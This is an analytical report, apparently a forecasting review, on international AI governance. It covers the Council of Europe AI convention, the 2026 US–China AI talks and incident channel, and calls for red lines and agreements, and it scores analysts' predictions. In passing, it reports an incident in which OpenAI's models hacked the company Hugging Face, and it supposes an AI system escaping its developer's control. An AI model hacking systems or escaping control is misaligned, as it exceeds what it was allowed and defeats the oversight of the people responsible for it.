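Moldova, Canada and Israel told a committee meeting in April 2026 that they were trying to speed up ratification, according to the Council of Europe's *Rapport de réunion* (2026). If all three ratify, four signatories will have done so, but Moldova is the only Council member among the four, so two more members would still have to ratify. The report mentions no American plans to ratify.

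### What it obliges parties to do

Parties must ensure that AI activities respect principles such as equality, privacy, transparency and accountability. They must repeatedly assess the risks that AI systems pose to human rights, democracy and the rule of law, and take steps to prevent or reduce them. If an AI system significantly affects someone's rights, that person must be able to complain to an authority and get enough information to challenge the system's decisions. People must also be told when they are dealing with a machine.

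The convention does not itself ban any uses of AI. Parties can prohibit or suspend particular uses, but according to *Swiss AI regulation*, an analysis by the law firm Homburger, they only have to assess whether specific rules are necessary.

These duties apply directly to public authorities and to companies acting on their behalf. For all other companies, each party can either apply the convention's obligations or take "other measures" that fulfil the treaty's aims. This option was a compromise, because the United States and some of its allies had wanted a treaty that covered only public bodies by default. Norway has declared that it will apply the obligations to companies, while Ukraine has chosen other measures. The EU will apply the obligations through its existing AI Act.

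Parties don't have to apply the convention when protecting their national security interests, but they must still respect international law and democratic institutions. The convention doesn't cover national defence. It also doesn't cover research and development, unless testing a system could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law.

If a company trains a new frontier model in a country that is party to the convention, the convention doesn't apply to the training run, because it is research and development. Testing the model on real job applicants would be covered, because the test could affect their rights. Once the model is on sale, a tax office that uses it must follow the convention's rules, and a bank must follow whatever rules the country has chosen for companies. An intelligence agency could be exempt, and the army would be exempt. None of this depends on how much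 computing power the company used or how dangerous the model's abilities are.

The EU is a partial exception, because its AI Act imposes extra duties on developers of the most powerful models. But those duties come from EU law and existed before the EU ratified the convention. It doesn't require any other party to copy them.

### The convention and the forecasting questions

The question "Will governments sign a binding AI treaty?" would have resolved yes in September 2024, but the main forecasting questions are stricter. The table shows whether the convention would satisfy each question's published wording.

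| Question | At signature | On entry into force | What decides it |
|---|---|---|---|
| US and China sign an AI treaty (Metaculus) | No, only the US signed | No | China can join later, but not by signing |
| US and China are party to an AI treaty (Metaculus) | No | Only if the US ratifies and China joins | Whether the convention "controls or monitors AI development" |
| US and China agree to limit frontier AI (Metaculus) | No | Never | It contains no limit |
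| US signs a ban on autonomous weapons (Metaculus) | No | Never | Defence is excluded |
| New AI safety organisation with three G7 members (Metaculus) | No | Probably not | Whether regular meetings of the parties are an organisation |
| AI watchdog by 30 May 2027 (Manifold) | No | Probably not | A fifth ratification would be needed by 31 January |
| Halt to frontier development (Manifold) | No | Never | It halts nothing |
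| US and China sign a treaty on openness about training runs (AI Pathways) | No | Never | It has no such duty |
| Binding treaty in force by 2035 (Council on Foreign Relations) | No | Possibly | Whether compulsory reporting is enough |

The convention also currently fails all four tests of a substantive agreement. It will pass the test of legal force once it takes effect, but it will still fail the other three because it sets no limit on frontier AI, China does not participate, and it has no inspections.

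If China joined the convention, its decision would count differently under Metaculus' two treaty questions. Only the Council's members, the EU and the states that helped negotiate the convention can sign it. After it enters into force, the Council can invite other countries to accede, which means joining in one step without signing first. If China acceded and the United States ratified, both would be parties, but someone judging the questions literally would have to say that China had never signed. Both questions also require a treaty that controls or monitors AI development, and the convention's exclusion of research is a good reason to think it doesn't qualify.

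Whether the convention counts is least clear for the Council on Foreign Relations question. The convention is multilateral, will be binding, and covers a government's use of frontier models. The question also requires verification or enforcement "beyond voluntary reporting". Parties to the convention will have to report to the Conference of the Parties, which reviews how they are carrying it out, and they must have domestic oversight bodies. Because this reporting is compulsory, a lenient reader could count the convention. But the survey's model for verification or enforcement was nuclear inspections, and the convention has nothing like them.

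This ambiguity can change a forecast a lot. Suppose someone gives an 85% chance that the convention will be in force by the deadline, and a 15% chance that a judge would count it. The convention alone then creates about a 13% chance of a yes (0.85 × 0.15), even if governments never negotiate anything about frontier AI.

### What question writers can learn from it

Forecasting question writers should specify the duty a treaty must impose, not just its subject. The convention would count as "a treaty on AI" but not as "a treaty that caps the computation used in training". They should also state whether accession counts as signing. Naming the convention as an example that doesn't count would remove most of the remaining doubt.

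The word "party" also needs a definition, because a question about who is "party" to the convention could resolve either way today. The Council of Europe's *Framework Convention Marks Two Years* (2026) calls the EU the convention's "first Party", but under the Vienna Convention's definition, the treaty has no parties until it is in force.

Finally, the judge should rely on the depositary, the organisation or government that keeps a treaty's official records. For this convention it is the Council of Europe.

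A question that avoids these problems might read: "By 31 December 2034, will a treaty be in force for both the United States and China, according to its depositary, that caps the computation used to train AI models or requires both countries to disclose large training runs?"

### What people expected, and what happened

At a conference session in mid-2024, a speaker quoted in Digital Watch's *Main Topic 3* called the schedule intense and hoped that "at least some countries" would be ready to sign the convention in September. It drew ten signatories on the first day, exceeding that modest hope.

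Ratification has been slow. On the day of the signing, the Council's Secretary General, Marija Pejčinović Burić, said she hoped ratifications would follow quickly, according to Eunews. The first came 20 months later, from the EU, which already had an AI law it could use to carry out the convention.

Switzerland shows how domestic lawmaking can slow ratification even with political support. A Swiss official chaired the negotiations, and the government decided in February 2025 to ratify. The Swiss Federal Chancellery's *Regulation of AI* set out a plan to publish a draft law for consultation by the end of 2026, but *Artificial intelligence*, from the Swiss communications office OFCOM, now gives spring 2027. Parliament can take up the bill only after the consultation, so Swiss ratification before 2028 is unlikely.

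The Council's 2001 convention on cybercrime is a useful comparison because it also needed five ratifications, including three from members. It had four 27 months after opening for signature and took effect after 31 months. The AI convention has one after 27 months. If the remaining four arrived at the same pace, the fifth would come around the end of 2035. But a single ratification is a poor basis for extrapolation, and governments that began preparing laws at about the same time may well finish close together. The AI convention seems more likely than not to take effect by the end of 2029.

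A treaty on frontier AI could face similar delays. Many governments have needed more than two years to ratify this convention, which requires little of them, so even if the United States and China sign a frontier AI treaty in 2029, they may not both be parties by 2030. Frightened governments could move faster, but a treaty with foreign inspectors would also give legislatures much more to object to.

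### A precedent, or a treaty that asks too little

Supporters see the convention as a foundation. The United States, the EU, Japan and Israel have agreed on one legal text about AI, with shared definitions and a body that will review how parties apply it. South Korea and Egypt asked to observe the committee responsible for the convention, and both called the convention a valuable international reference. A speaker presenting the convention described it as a starting point, not a perfect end product, according to a session summary by Digital Watch.

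Critics think governments gave up too much to attract so many signatures. Leblanc reports in *Council of Europe adopts first international treaty on regulating AI* that the drafters aimed for the broadest possible acceptance. In March 2024 the EU's data protection supervisor warned that the provisions were so general that countries would apply them differently. Francesca Fanucci, a lawyer who took part in the drafting for civil society groups, told Reuters in September 2024 that the text had become a broad set of principles full of caveats. She also objected to the exemption for national security and the lighter treatment of companies. Swissinfo similarly describes the treaty as aimed mainly at the public sector and says countries have wide scope in how they implement it.

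The critics are right about the duties, and the concessions have so far achieved less than they appeared to. The United States might well have refused to sign a text that covered all companies directly. But it has not ratified the treaty, and the Trump administration opposes international oversight of AI, so the concessions may end up weakening the treaty for countries that would have accepted a stronger one.

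The convention is still some evidence that governments can write binding AI law quickly when they have to give up little. It is much weaker evidence about whether they would accept limits on frontier AI, because the negotiators left out military uses and the development of new models, where the United States and China compete most directly.

The convention could become more important if its parties added a protocol with firmer duties, as governments did with the ozone convention. They wouldn't have to wait for more ratifications, since governments adopted the Montreal Protocol a year before the ozone convention took effect. But the committee's agenda for April 2026 had no item on a protocol. The committee discussed guidance on assessing risks, consulting the people affected and buying AI systems for public bodies.

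## The US–China talks of 2026 and what was predicted of them

The Council of Europe's convention does not include China or cover national defence, but the United States and China have held their own talks on military AI and, more recently, frontier AI. On 16 November 2024, in Lima, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that humans should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. Both governments included this promise in their written accounts of the meeting. It is a political commitment, and neither side can check whether the other keeps it. It does not restrict AI development.

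Donald Trump met Xi in Beijing in May 2026, in Washington in September and in Shenzhen in November. Analysts published predictions shortly before some of these meetings, and most of the results came within days, so we can check these predictions much sooner than forecasts about 2030 or 2035.

### The nuclear forecasts of 2022

The Institute for Security and Technology and Metaculus began forecasting AI and nuclear risk two years before the Lima meeting. *Forecasting the AI and Nuclear Landscape* (Wehsener, Walker and colleagues, 2022) collected estimates from Metaculus' Pro Forecasters, who come from the top 2% of its users. The project was meant to judge whether confidence-building measures between nuclear powers would succeed, and the Lima promise is such a measure. But none of the published questions was about a promise of human control, so there is no forecast of it to score.

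The forecasts do help to show how little outsiders could learn about whether the promise is being kept. The Pro Forecasters gave a 20% chance that the United States would make neural networks an essential part of its nuclear command systems by 2028 and that the public would know by 2038. For China the figure was 15%. One forecaster split the estimate into two parts:

United States: 60% chance of adoption × 35% chance of disclosure = 21%

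China: 70% × 15% = 10.5%

This forecaster thought China was more likely to adopt the technology but only half as likely to be seen doing so. A network that removes noise from a radar signal would not break the Lima promise, because a person could still decide whether to fire. But if outsiders would miss most changes to these systems, they would probably also miss one that broke the promise.

### Beijing, May

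Trump's visit to China on 14 and 15 May was the first by an American president since 2017. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Secures Historic Deals with China* (2026) announced that the two countries would build a "constructive relationship of strategic stability". The Asia Group's *Washington and Beijing Produce Divergent Readouts on Trump-Xi Summit* (2026) traces this wording to Xi and notes that the two governments' accounts differed on commercial details, geopolitics and rare earths. The Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs emphasised that the presidents would stay in touch and prepare for Xi's visit to Washington in the autumn.

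Stan (2026) reports in *The last Trump-Xi AI talks produced nothing. Round two* that Trump and Xi discussed AI guardrails but signed nothing. Tsinghua's Center for International Security and Strategy reports that they agreed to start an intergovernmental dialogue on AI. These accounts can both be right, since the two presidents could have agreed to hold talks without signing anything.

Under the Polymarket contract on an AI safety channel, a Chinese statement about a dialogue would not have counted without an announcement from the Trump administration.

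*Unpacking President Trump's Visit to China* (2026), from the Washington think tank CSIS, predicted on 15 May that the summit would probably be the first of four Trump–Xi meetings that year. In July, after Reuters reported that AI talks were planned for September, Paul Triolo of the advisory firm DGA-Albright Stonebridge Group predicted that the two sides would try to agree on basic terms, such as what counts as a frontier model (Washington Examiner, *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September*).

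According to Asia Times (2026), Chinese commentators thought Washington wanted the talks because it feared losing the AI race, but they expected it to tighten its controls on Chinese AI anyway.

### Washington, September

On 20 September, four days before the summit, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent met Chinese officials in New York and proposed that the two governments notify each other of AI incidents that affect national security. The proposal left out chip export controls, and Beijing did not immediately say whether it accepted (Stanciuc, 2026, *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*). China's commerce ministry later called the New York meeting the countries' first dialogue on AI. It was the first under Trump, but officials from both countries had already met on AI in Geneva in May 2024.

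At the same time, Trump was publicly rejecting new limits. *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that he told the UN General Assembly the United States opposed any "globalist scheme" to control AI. On the morning of the summit, Trump posted that he wanted to leave the technology "exactly where it is", adding, "Our guardrail is the DOJ!" (the Department of Justice). He also claimed that China took the same position. Hours later, Xi said at the White House that the two countries had a responsibility to keep AI "always under human control". The Business Times interpreted Xi's remarks as showing some openness to limits (*'Under human control'*, 2026). China's account of the talks said the two sides could continue their dialogue and jointly prevent misuse of AI, according to *'Always under human control'* (Stan, 2026).

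After the talks, the two governments published the results in parallel texts. The White House included its text in *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026), published late on 25 September, and the Chinese State Council published its own the next day. Both texts, quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), announce a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a channel between the governments for AI incidents.

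The American and Chinese texts are almost identical, with two differences. The next exchange is to take place "by November 2026" in the American text and "in November 2026" in the Chinese one. According to Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, the White House also said both sides had agreed to call the technology "super intelligence", the term Trump prefers. The Chinese text uses "AI" throughout.

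These texts include both countries, but they fail the other three tests of a substantive agreement. They are announcements rather than a treaty, they set no limit on AI, and they provide no way to check whether a government has reported an incident. Berkowitz points out that it is also unclear which incidents would be serious enough to report, or what each side would have to tell the other. For example, neither text settles whether Washington would have to alert Beijing to an incident like the one that summer in which OpenAI's models hacked the AI company Hugging Face.

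Analysts published three sets of predictions in the ten days before the summit. The headline of the Atlantic Council's *Don't count on Trump and Xi to slow down AI* (14 September 2026) continues, "Don't count them out either." *AI Safety* (Lewis, Rostoum and colleagues, 21 September 2026) gave the expectations of fellows of the Center for European Policy Analysis (CEPA). One of them, Kevin Allison, expected "a working group, hotline, or framework for future talks" at best, and no signed agreement with meaningful breakthroughs. A day later, in *The Narrow Path to a Trump-Xi AI Deal*, Campbell (2026) called a sweeping agreement to slow AI unlikely but thought narrower cooperation on the worst risks might be possible.

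### Shenzhen, November

Bessent said in a speech on 10 November that the Shenzhen meeting would advance the new dialogue. The two governments also expected to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, according to *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). But EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Develop Direct Alert Channel for Superintelligence Incidents* (2026) noted that Bessent gave no start date for the incident channel. A week later, there was still no public information on who would staff it or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

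Trump and Xi met on 19 November. Afterwards, Trump said they had agreed that some "joint guardrails" were needed but gave no details, according to Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front* (December 2026). China again said in its account that AI should stay "always under human control". The exact American wording is uncertain, since BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reports "minimum" rather than "joint" guardrails. Joint guardrails could mean only that both countries adopt similar rules at home, without any obligation to each other. Trump also warned at the talks that regulation could hamper innovation, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026).

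Bessent described the most specific result in a television interview on 20 November. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) quotes two versions of the understanding. In one, humans should always be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes. In the other, AI should not act autonomously in "major military actions". The first version would cover a drone choosing a single target, while the second probably would not.

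Voice of America reported in *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (November 2026) that neither version appeared in the written statements released after the talks. Udinmwen (2026) reported in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that by 28 November neither government had explained how the understanding would work. The understanding covers more than the 2024 Lima promise, which was only about nuclear weapons. But it is weaker in form, because the evidence for it is what an American minister said on television, while the Lima promise appeared in two written texts that anyone could compare.

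On the day of that interview, American diplomats in Geneva were opposing binding rules on autonomous weapons. A government can favour human control and still refuse to be legally bound to it. The two positions suggest that the Trump administration objects less to the principle of human control than to the legal obligation that a substantive agreement needs.

### How the predictions did

| Prediction | Date | What would have proved it wrong | Result |
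|---|---|---|---|
| Probably four Trump–Xi meetings in 2026 (CSIS) | 15 May | Any other number by 31 December | Three so far, a fourth due in December |
| 7% chance of a US announcement of an AI channel or dialogue by 22 May (Polymarket) | 17 May | Not applicable to a single probability | Unclear how the contract ended |
| An attempt to define terms such as "frontier model" (Triolo) | July | Evidence that nobody tried | No definition in the September texts |
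| Tighter US controls on Chinese AI (Chinese commentators) | July | Nothing, as it had no deadline | New chip restrictions on 16 November |
| A hotline, working group or framework at best (Allison) | 21 September | A signed agreement with real breakthroughs | A dialogue and an incident channel |
| A sweeping deal is unlikely, narrower cooperation is possible (Campbell) | 22 September | Nothing, strictly speaking | Narrow cooperation |

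Allison's prediction was the most precise of those about the content of an AI agreement, and it was right. But it was fairly safe, because "at best" sets only an upper limit, and the prediction would also have been correct if the summit had produced nothing. Allison also made it a day after Bessent had proposed the incident channel, when a hotline was already the most likely result. Giving a probability of a channel before 20 September would have been a harder test.

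The Atlantic Council headline allows for either outcome, so it can't be scored. Campbell's "unlikely" would earn a good Brier score at almost any probability assigned to it, but so would the same forecast for most past summits. These predictions are evidence that analysts understood how far apart the two governments were, but not that they could tell when the gap would narrow.

Trump's public remarks would have misled a forecaster who took them literally. On 24 September, Trump said he wanted to leave AI where it was. Late the next day, the White House announced the dialogue and the channel. Roytburg had already noticed that the administration's public position and its private diplomacy did not fully match. Bessent's proposal in New York, which was public before the summit began, was a better guide to the outcome.

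It will soon be clear whether the CSIS prediction was right, but it is mainly about scheduling. The visit to Washington already had a date when CSIS made the prediction, and the other two meetings were to take place around summits that China and the United States were hosting anyway.

Manifold's *US-China Track 1 AI dialogue commits to shared AI safety benchmark* (2026) asks whether the two governments will commit to a shared set of safety tests by the end of 2027. Its 25% probability seems to be a starting value that nobody has traded on. The automated system that created the question estimated 7% in April. With less time left, that becomes about 4% by December 2026.

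The September texts would probably meet the question's requirement for a joint statement, since the two governments published nearly identical wording within a day. Exchanging testing methods, as Bessent proposed, would not be enough, because the question requires a named framework or agreed technical details and excludes even mutual recognition of separate national standards. A probability of 25% is hard to justify, but a forecaster could reasonably give one somewhat above 4% because the two governments now plan to discuss testing.

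### A first step or a substitute

On a hopeful reading, the channel is the first step towards limits, because officials who exchange warnings get to know each other and learn which information they can trust. Kelly, Mishra and Murphy say in the title of *Before the first AI crisis* (2026) that Washington and Beijing "need a habit of talking". Analysts who spoke to CBS News for *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) saw no breakthrough at the September summit, but thought its working groups could stop disputes from escalating. Bessent said in November that more advanced AI would require cooperation in "new areas of risk management".

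The United States and the Soviet Union began negotiating arms limits in 1969. Those negotiations produced a September 1971 agreement to notify each other immediately of any accident that might set off a nuclear weapon and, eight months later, the treaty limiting missile defences. The United States and China have an incident channel but are not negotiating limits, so the Cold War precedent supports the hopeful reading less than the eight-month gap might suggest.

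The channel could also substitute for limits, because it lets both presidents show that they take the danger seriously without requiring either country to slow down. *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (2026) describes the dialogue as having no commitment to slow AI development. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced chips, including those in overseas data centres. Bessent said after the meeting that American companies needed to keep their lead because it was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models.

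In September, Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, proposed to the UN Security Council that governments begin with small agreements every country could accept, such as a ban on using AI to make biological weapons, then build ways to verify each other's promises, and then set up a global alert system. Washington and Beijing have started with alerts, which he put last and which require neither limits nor inspections. They may have done so because alerts are the easiest place to begin, or because neither government wants to go further.

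The view that the talks are a substitute for limits fits the public record slightly better for now, because neither government has announced any talks on limits. But a government can set up a channel to avoid limits and later use it to negotiate them, especially if an accident changes its mind. An informal arrangement can also lapse. Elly Rostoum, another of the CEPA fellows, recalled that the two countries had agreed in the mid-2010s to stop hacking each other, and thought that deal was "pretty much gone now".

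These developments don't justify a large change to Metaculus's June estimate of a 9% chance of a US–China agreement to limit frontier AI before 2029. The passing of time alone would have lowered that estimate to about 7.5% by December. The channel and Trump's mention of joint guardrails are reasons to raise it slightly from there. The military understanding doesn't justify an increase, because it concerns how armed forces use AI rather than what companies may develop.

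### Events that would separate the two readings

The follow-up round of the dialogue was due in November. It is unclear whether the round took place separately from the presidents' meeting. If "by November" in the American text meant before the month began, that deadline had passed when EconoTimes described the talks as still due on 17 November.

Even a successful round would do little to show which reading is right, because talks that serve as a substitute also have to look active. Suppose a forecaster considers the two readings equally likely and gives events over the next year the invented probabilities in the second and third columns below. The last two columns are calculated from these assumptions.

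| Event | Chance if the channel is a first step | Chance if it is a substitute | Belief in a first step if it happens | If it doesn't |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Another round of the dialogue takes place | 90% | 80% | 53% | 33% |
| Governments publish which incidents require an alert | 50% | 20% | 71% | 38% |
| Governments appoint negotiators to discuss limits | 20% | 2% | 91% | 45% |

For the first row, belief in a first step after the event is 0.90 / (0.90 + 0.80), or 53%. A cancelled round would therefore be more informative than one that goes ahead. By contrast, the appointment of negotiators would be strong evidence of a first step, but a year without one would change little, because governments that intend to negotiate limits may still take more than a year to appoint negotiators.

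The agenda of the next round would be more informative than the fact that it happened. Rules on who receives an alert and how quickly they must respond would make the channel work better, but they would fit both readings. A duty to give advance notice of large training runs would bring the two governments closer to limits, because each would have to disclose what its companies are building before anything goes wrong. Adding chip controls to the talks would also be a sign of real bargaining. Loosening those controls was one of Xi's main requests in September, so it is the most obvious concession Washington could offer in return for limits.

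The first serious incident will test whether the channel works. In February 2023, after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister declined a call from the American defence secretary even though the two militaries had a hotline. It would be a much better sign if one government promptly warned the other that an AI system had escaped its developer's control, particularly if the government giving the warning had reason to be embarrassed.

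Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami. They could put the military understanding into a text that both governments publish, as Biden and Xi did with the nuclear promise. Such a text would show whether China accepts Bessent's description of what the two presidents agreed, though it would still not limit frontier AI.

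## Calls for a global AI agreement by a set date, and how they have fared

The Miami summit is also the last big gathering of world leaders before another deadline passes. In September 2025, scientists, former politicians and AI company staff asked governments to agree by the end of 2026 on "red lines" for AI, meaning international bans on uses or behaviours too dangerous to allow under any circumstances. With less than four weeks left, governments have not agreed on red lines or begun to negotiate them.

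### The red lines call

Two non-profit groups, the French Center for AI Safety (CeSIA) and The Future Society, launched the *Global Call for AI Red Lines* (2025) during the UN General Assembly. It began with more than 200 prominent signatories and now has over 300, including 15 winners of a Nobel Prize or the Turing Award, computer science's highest honour. Other signatories include OpenAI's chief scientist, Anthropic's head of information security, several leading Chinese academics, and Z.ai, the Chinese company behind the GLM models. Eleven signatories are former heads of state or ministers, but none could commit the American or Chinese government to anything.

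The call is for an international agreement on red lines that are "operational, with robust enforcement mechanisms". The organisers' list of next steps sets a much easier target for the end of 2026. Either the General Assembly would pass a resolution welcoming a set of red lines and inviting negotiations, or a group of willing governments would announce talks on a binding treaty. Guterres's deadline for an autonomous weapons treaty was similarly ambiguous, since some people took it as a deadline for starting negotiations.

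The campaign doesn't endorse particular red lines, but it gives examples ranging from AI control of nuclear launches to systems that can copy or greatly improve themselves without human permission. This made the call easier to sign, but left governments to decide on the red lines, which is the hardest part of the work.

The organisers hoped that governments would endorse some initial red lines at a summit in India in February 2026 and define a fuller set at a UN meeting in Geneva in July. The India summit produced a voluntary declaration without red lines. In September, the UN human rights chief, Volker Türk, was still calling for agreed red lines (Stanciuc, *UN rights chief calls for international red lines on AI*, 2026). Later that month, the organisers asked governments to open negotiations "now" and made a limit on AI that improves itself their main demand (CeSIA, The Future Society and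 AI Safety Connect, *Statement on RSI 2026*, 2026).

Two texts from the autumn come closest to the easier target. In September, leaders from 20 countries and the European Commission published *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026). They want UN members to "explore creating an international institution" that could set standards and enable verification. This falls short of opening treaty talks, and neither the United States nor China signed the call.

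The other text is a Russian draft resolution on AI governance, which a General Assembly committee approved in late November by 79 votes to 57. It affirms the UN's role in discussing non-military AI, over objections from the United States and the European Union, according to EconoTimes' *UN committee approves AI governance draft after divided vote* (2026). Kommersant's *Зампостпреда при ООН* (2026) reports that the full Assembly will consider it in December. Even if it passes, a resolution about where to hold discussions is not an agreement on what to ban. The vote also shows how much harder agreement at the UN has become. In March 2024, the Assembly adopted an American resolution on safe AI without a vote. Mills's *UN Pushes AI Governance as China Courts Developing Nations* (2026) notes that more than 120 countries co-sponsored it.

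The organisers chose 2026 because they expected AI to become dangerous quickly. They cite a median expert forecast that AI could copy itself and spread across the internet by 2027. This forecast is a good reason to want an agreement soon, but not evidence that governments can reach one in 15 months.

Governments have occasionally worked that fast. In October 1996, Canada launched talks on a landmine ban with a deadline of the end of 1997, and governments signed the ban after 14 months. But Canada could host the talks itself, while the red lines organisers had to persuade a government to host theirs.

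One of the several precedents the organisers list, the UN effort to ban human cloning, is less encouraging than they suggest. France and Germany asked the UN in 2001 for a binding ban on cloning human beings. In 2005, the General Assembly instead adopted a non-binding declaration, by 84 votes to 34. A red lines resolution could easily lead to a non-binding declaration too.

### An atomic energy agency for AI

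In May 2023, OpenAI's leaders wrote that the world would probably "eventually" need something like the International Atomic Energy Agency for superintelligence, with the power to inspect AI systems and restrict their use. They gave no date. The following month, UN Secretary-General António Guterres said he favoured the idea, but that only member states could create such an agency. His advisory body on AI considered the idea but, in September 2024, did not recommend setting up an agency yet.

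More than three years after OpenAI's proposal, no such agency exists. The leaders' call of September 2026 revives the idea, now with the backing of serving heads of government. *The Group Chat Where World Leaders Are Racing to Create AI Controls* (Zeff, Hinshaw and Parkinson, 2026) reports that Norway's prime minister texted Canada's Mark Carney an invitation to join, and Carney accepted within ten minutes. Carney has proposed a "technology stability" body to help set norms. The same leaders and their aides described the United States as reluctant to address the risks, and an inspectorate without access to American data centres would miss most frontier AI development.

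China proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization in July 2025 and launched it a year later with 29 signatory countries, according to Mills. Founding it was easier than giving it inspectors would be, because its work of promoting cooperation and development doesn't require any country to open its laboratories.

### Summits and UN bodies

Britain had modest aims for the first AI safety summit, held at Bletchley Park in November 2023. It wanted a shared understanding of the risks from frontier AI and a process for further talks. Twenty-eight countries, including the United States and China, signed a declaration that met both aims.

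The next summit, in Seoul in May 2024, produced two promises due before the Paris summit of February 2025. The companies that pledged to set limits on severe risks also agreed to publish their safety frameworks, and most did. Twenty-seven countries and the EU said they would develop proposals for shared risk thresholds, which was close to what the red lines campaign later asked for. The Paris summit ended without shared thresholds, and the United States and Britain declined to sign even its general declaration.

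The UN's plans worked out better. In September 2024, its members promised to create a scientific panel and a regular global dialogue on AI. The 40-member panel began its term in February 2026, over American objections, and the first dialogue took place in July as planned. According to allAfrica (2026), Guterres said 111 of the countries taking part had never joined a discussion on AI before.

Neither body can restrict anyone. The red lines organisers had hoped the panel would publish a brief on which red lines are clear and verifiable. In November it instead published one on helping countries build AI capacity, which includes testing systems in local languages. This work is useful but doesn't bring a limit on frontier AI any closer.

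### Three new initiatives

At the UN General Assembly in September 2026, 135 leaders raised concerns about AI, up from three in 2017, according to Global Issues' *Bridgetown AI summit to tackle safety as risks outpace capacity to respond* (2026). Three initiatives followed in November, and they differ mainly in how easy it will be to tell whether they succeeded.

On 23 November 2026, at a summit in Barbados, Guterres urged countries to develop a global framework for managing AI risks within a year, with independent oversight, according to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026). But allAfrica quotes him asking members only to "begin discussions" on one. Discussions will probably have begun by 23 November 2027, but the framework probably won't have been developed. UN members took almost 17 months to get from promising a scientific panel to appointing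 it, and that panel only gives advice. A framework with independent oversight that both the United States and China support seems to have about a 5% chance by the deadline. Guterres also leaves office at the end of December 2026, so someone else will have to pursue it.

**The Manchester Compact.** Britain takes over the G20 presidency in 2027, and Prime Minister Andy Burnham wants the group to agree a "Manchester Compact" on AI safety. The UK Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) lists four guardrails:

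- people can tell when AI is going wrong and step in
- developers are open about risks and quick to report incidents
- independent experts can check how developers manage the risks
- AI serves the public and stays out of the hands of bad actors

None of these limits what a company may build. Governments could also accept the first without knowing how to achieve it. Britain's AI Security Institute warned that current safety methods have "significant limitations" and that there is no reliable proof they will work on more powerful systems (The Straits Times, *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*, 2026).

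Krasodomski (2026) points out in *How the UK should push for safer AI* that Britain needs the support of the United States and China. Both belong to the G20, which works by consensus, so either could block the compact. A short statement of principles by the end of 2027 seems about as likely as not, because Xi already speaks of keeping AI under human control and Trump has accepted the idea of joint guardrails. A binding agreement is very unlikely. An earlier, smaller test will come within days, because the institute is due to publish details of new international standards before the Miami summit.

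On 9 November, President Emmanuel Macron of France gathered governments and AI companies to sign the *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (Government of the Netherlands, 2026). It commits signatories to a common framework for evaluating frontier models but sets no deadline for it. Developers promise to build in ways to shut their models down. They also promise to support independent evaluation "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk", which leaves a lot to their judgement.

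The declaration sets no common risk limits either, and CeSIA, one of the groups behind the red lines call, said it lacked teeth, according to *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026). The US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, joined the discussion, but the United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign. Stanciuc's early list of signatories has six countries and the Dutch government's has nine, while two weeks later Macron put the number at 18 heads of state and government. According to allAfrica, Macron also wants to make market access conditional on accepting the principles. If the EU did that, the Paris Call would matter much more than its text suggests.

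### Expectations since 2015

The table lists these initiatives alongside earlier expectations about AI agreements. Some of those expectations were people's promises or plans for their own actions, rather than forecasts or demands.

| Stated | By whom | Kind | Criterion | Due | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| July 2015 | AI and robotics researchers | Demand | Ban on offensive autonomous weapons | No date | No ban |
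| May 2023 | OpenAI's leaders | Forecast | Agency like the IAEA | "Eventually" | No agency |
| July 2023 | Guterres | Demand | Binding treaty on autonomous weapons | 2026 | Missed; two more years of drafting |
| September 2023 | British government | Aim | Shared view of risks, further talks | November 2023 | Met at Bletchley |
| 2024 | Metaculus forecasters | Forecast (1%) | US and China party to an AI treaty | 1 January 2025 | No treaty, as expected |
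| May 2024 | 27 countries and the EU | Pledge | Proposals for shared risk thresholds | February 2025 | Missed; no shared thresholds |
| May 2024 | 16 AI companies | Pledge | Published safety frameworks | February 2025 | Mostly met |
| Mid-2024 | Conference speaker | Hope | "At least some countries" sign the Council of Europe convention | September 2024 | Beaten, with ten signatories |
| August 2025 | UN General Assembly | Plan | First global dialogue on AI | July 2026 | Met |
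| September 2025 | Red lines signatories | Demand | Agreement on enforceable red lines | End of 2026 | None by 5 December |
| September 2026 | Kevin Allison, on the US–China talks | Forecast | A hotline, working group or framework at best | 24 September 2026 | Correct; a dialogue and an incident channel |
| November 2026 | Paris Call signatories | Pledge | Common framework for evaluating models | No date | Cannot be scored |
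| November 2026 | Guterres | Demand | Global framework with independent oversight | 23 November 2027 | Open |
| November 2026 | British government | Aim | Manchester Compact | End of 2027 | Open |

Nine rows have a due date that has passed or is about to. If the red lines deadline passes without an agreement, five of the nine expectations will have come true, one will have mostly come true, and three will have failed. The successes required very little. Governments held meetings, some of them signed a finished text, and two forecasts of no great breakthrough were correct. Only the three failed expectations required governments to accept, or at least propose, a shared limit on AI.

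President Biden's 2023 order that developers report large training runs is the clearest case of a policy going further in substance than expected. The AI Pathways participants had thought it unlikely. The order is not in the table because it wasn't international.

### How the choice of rows changes the result

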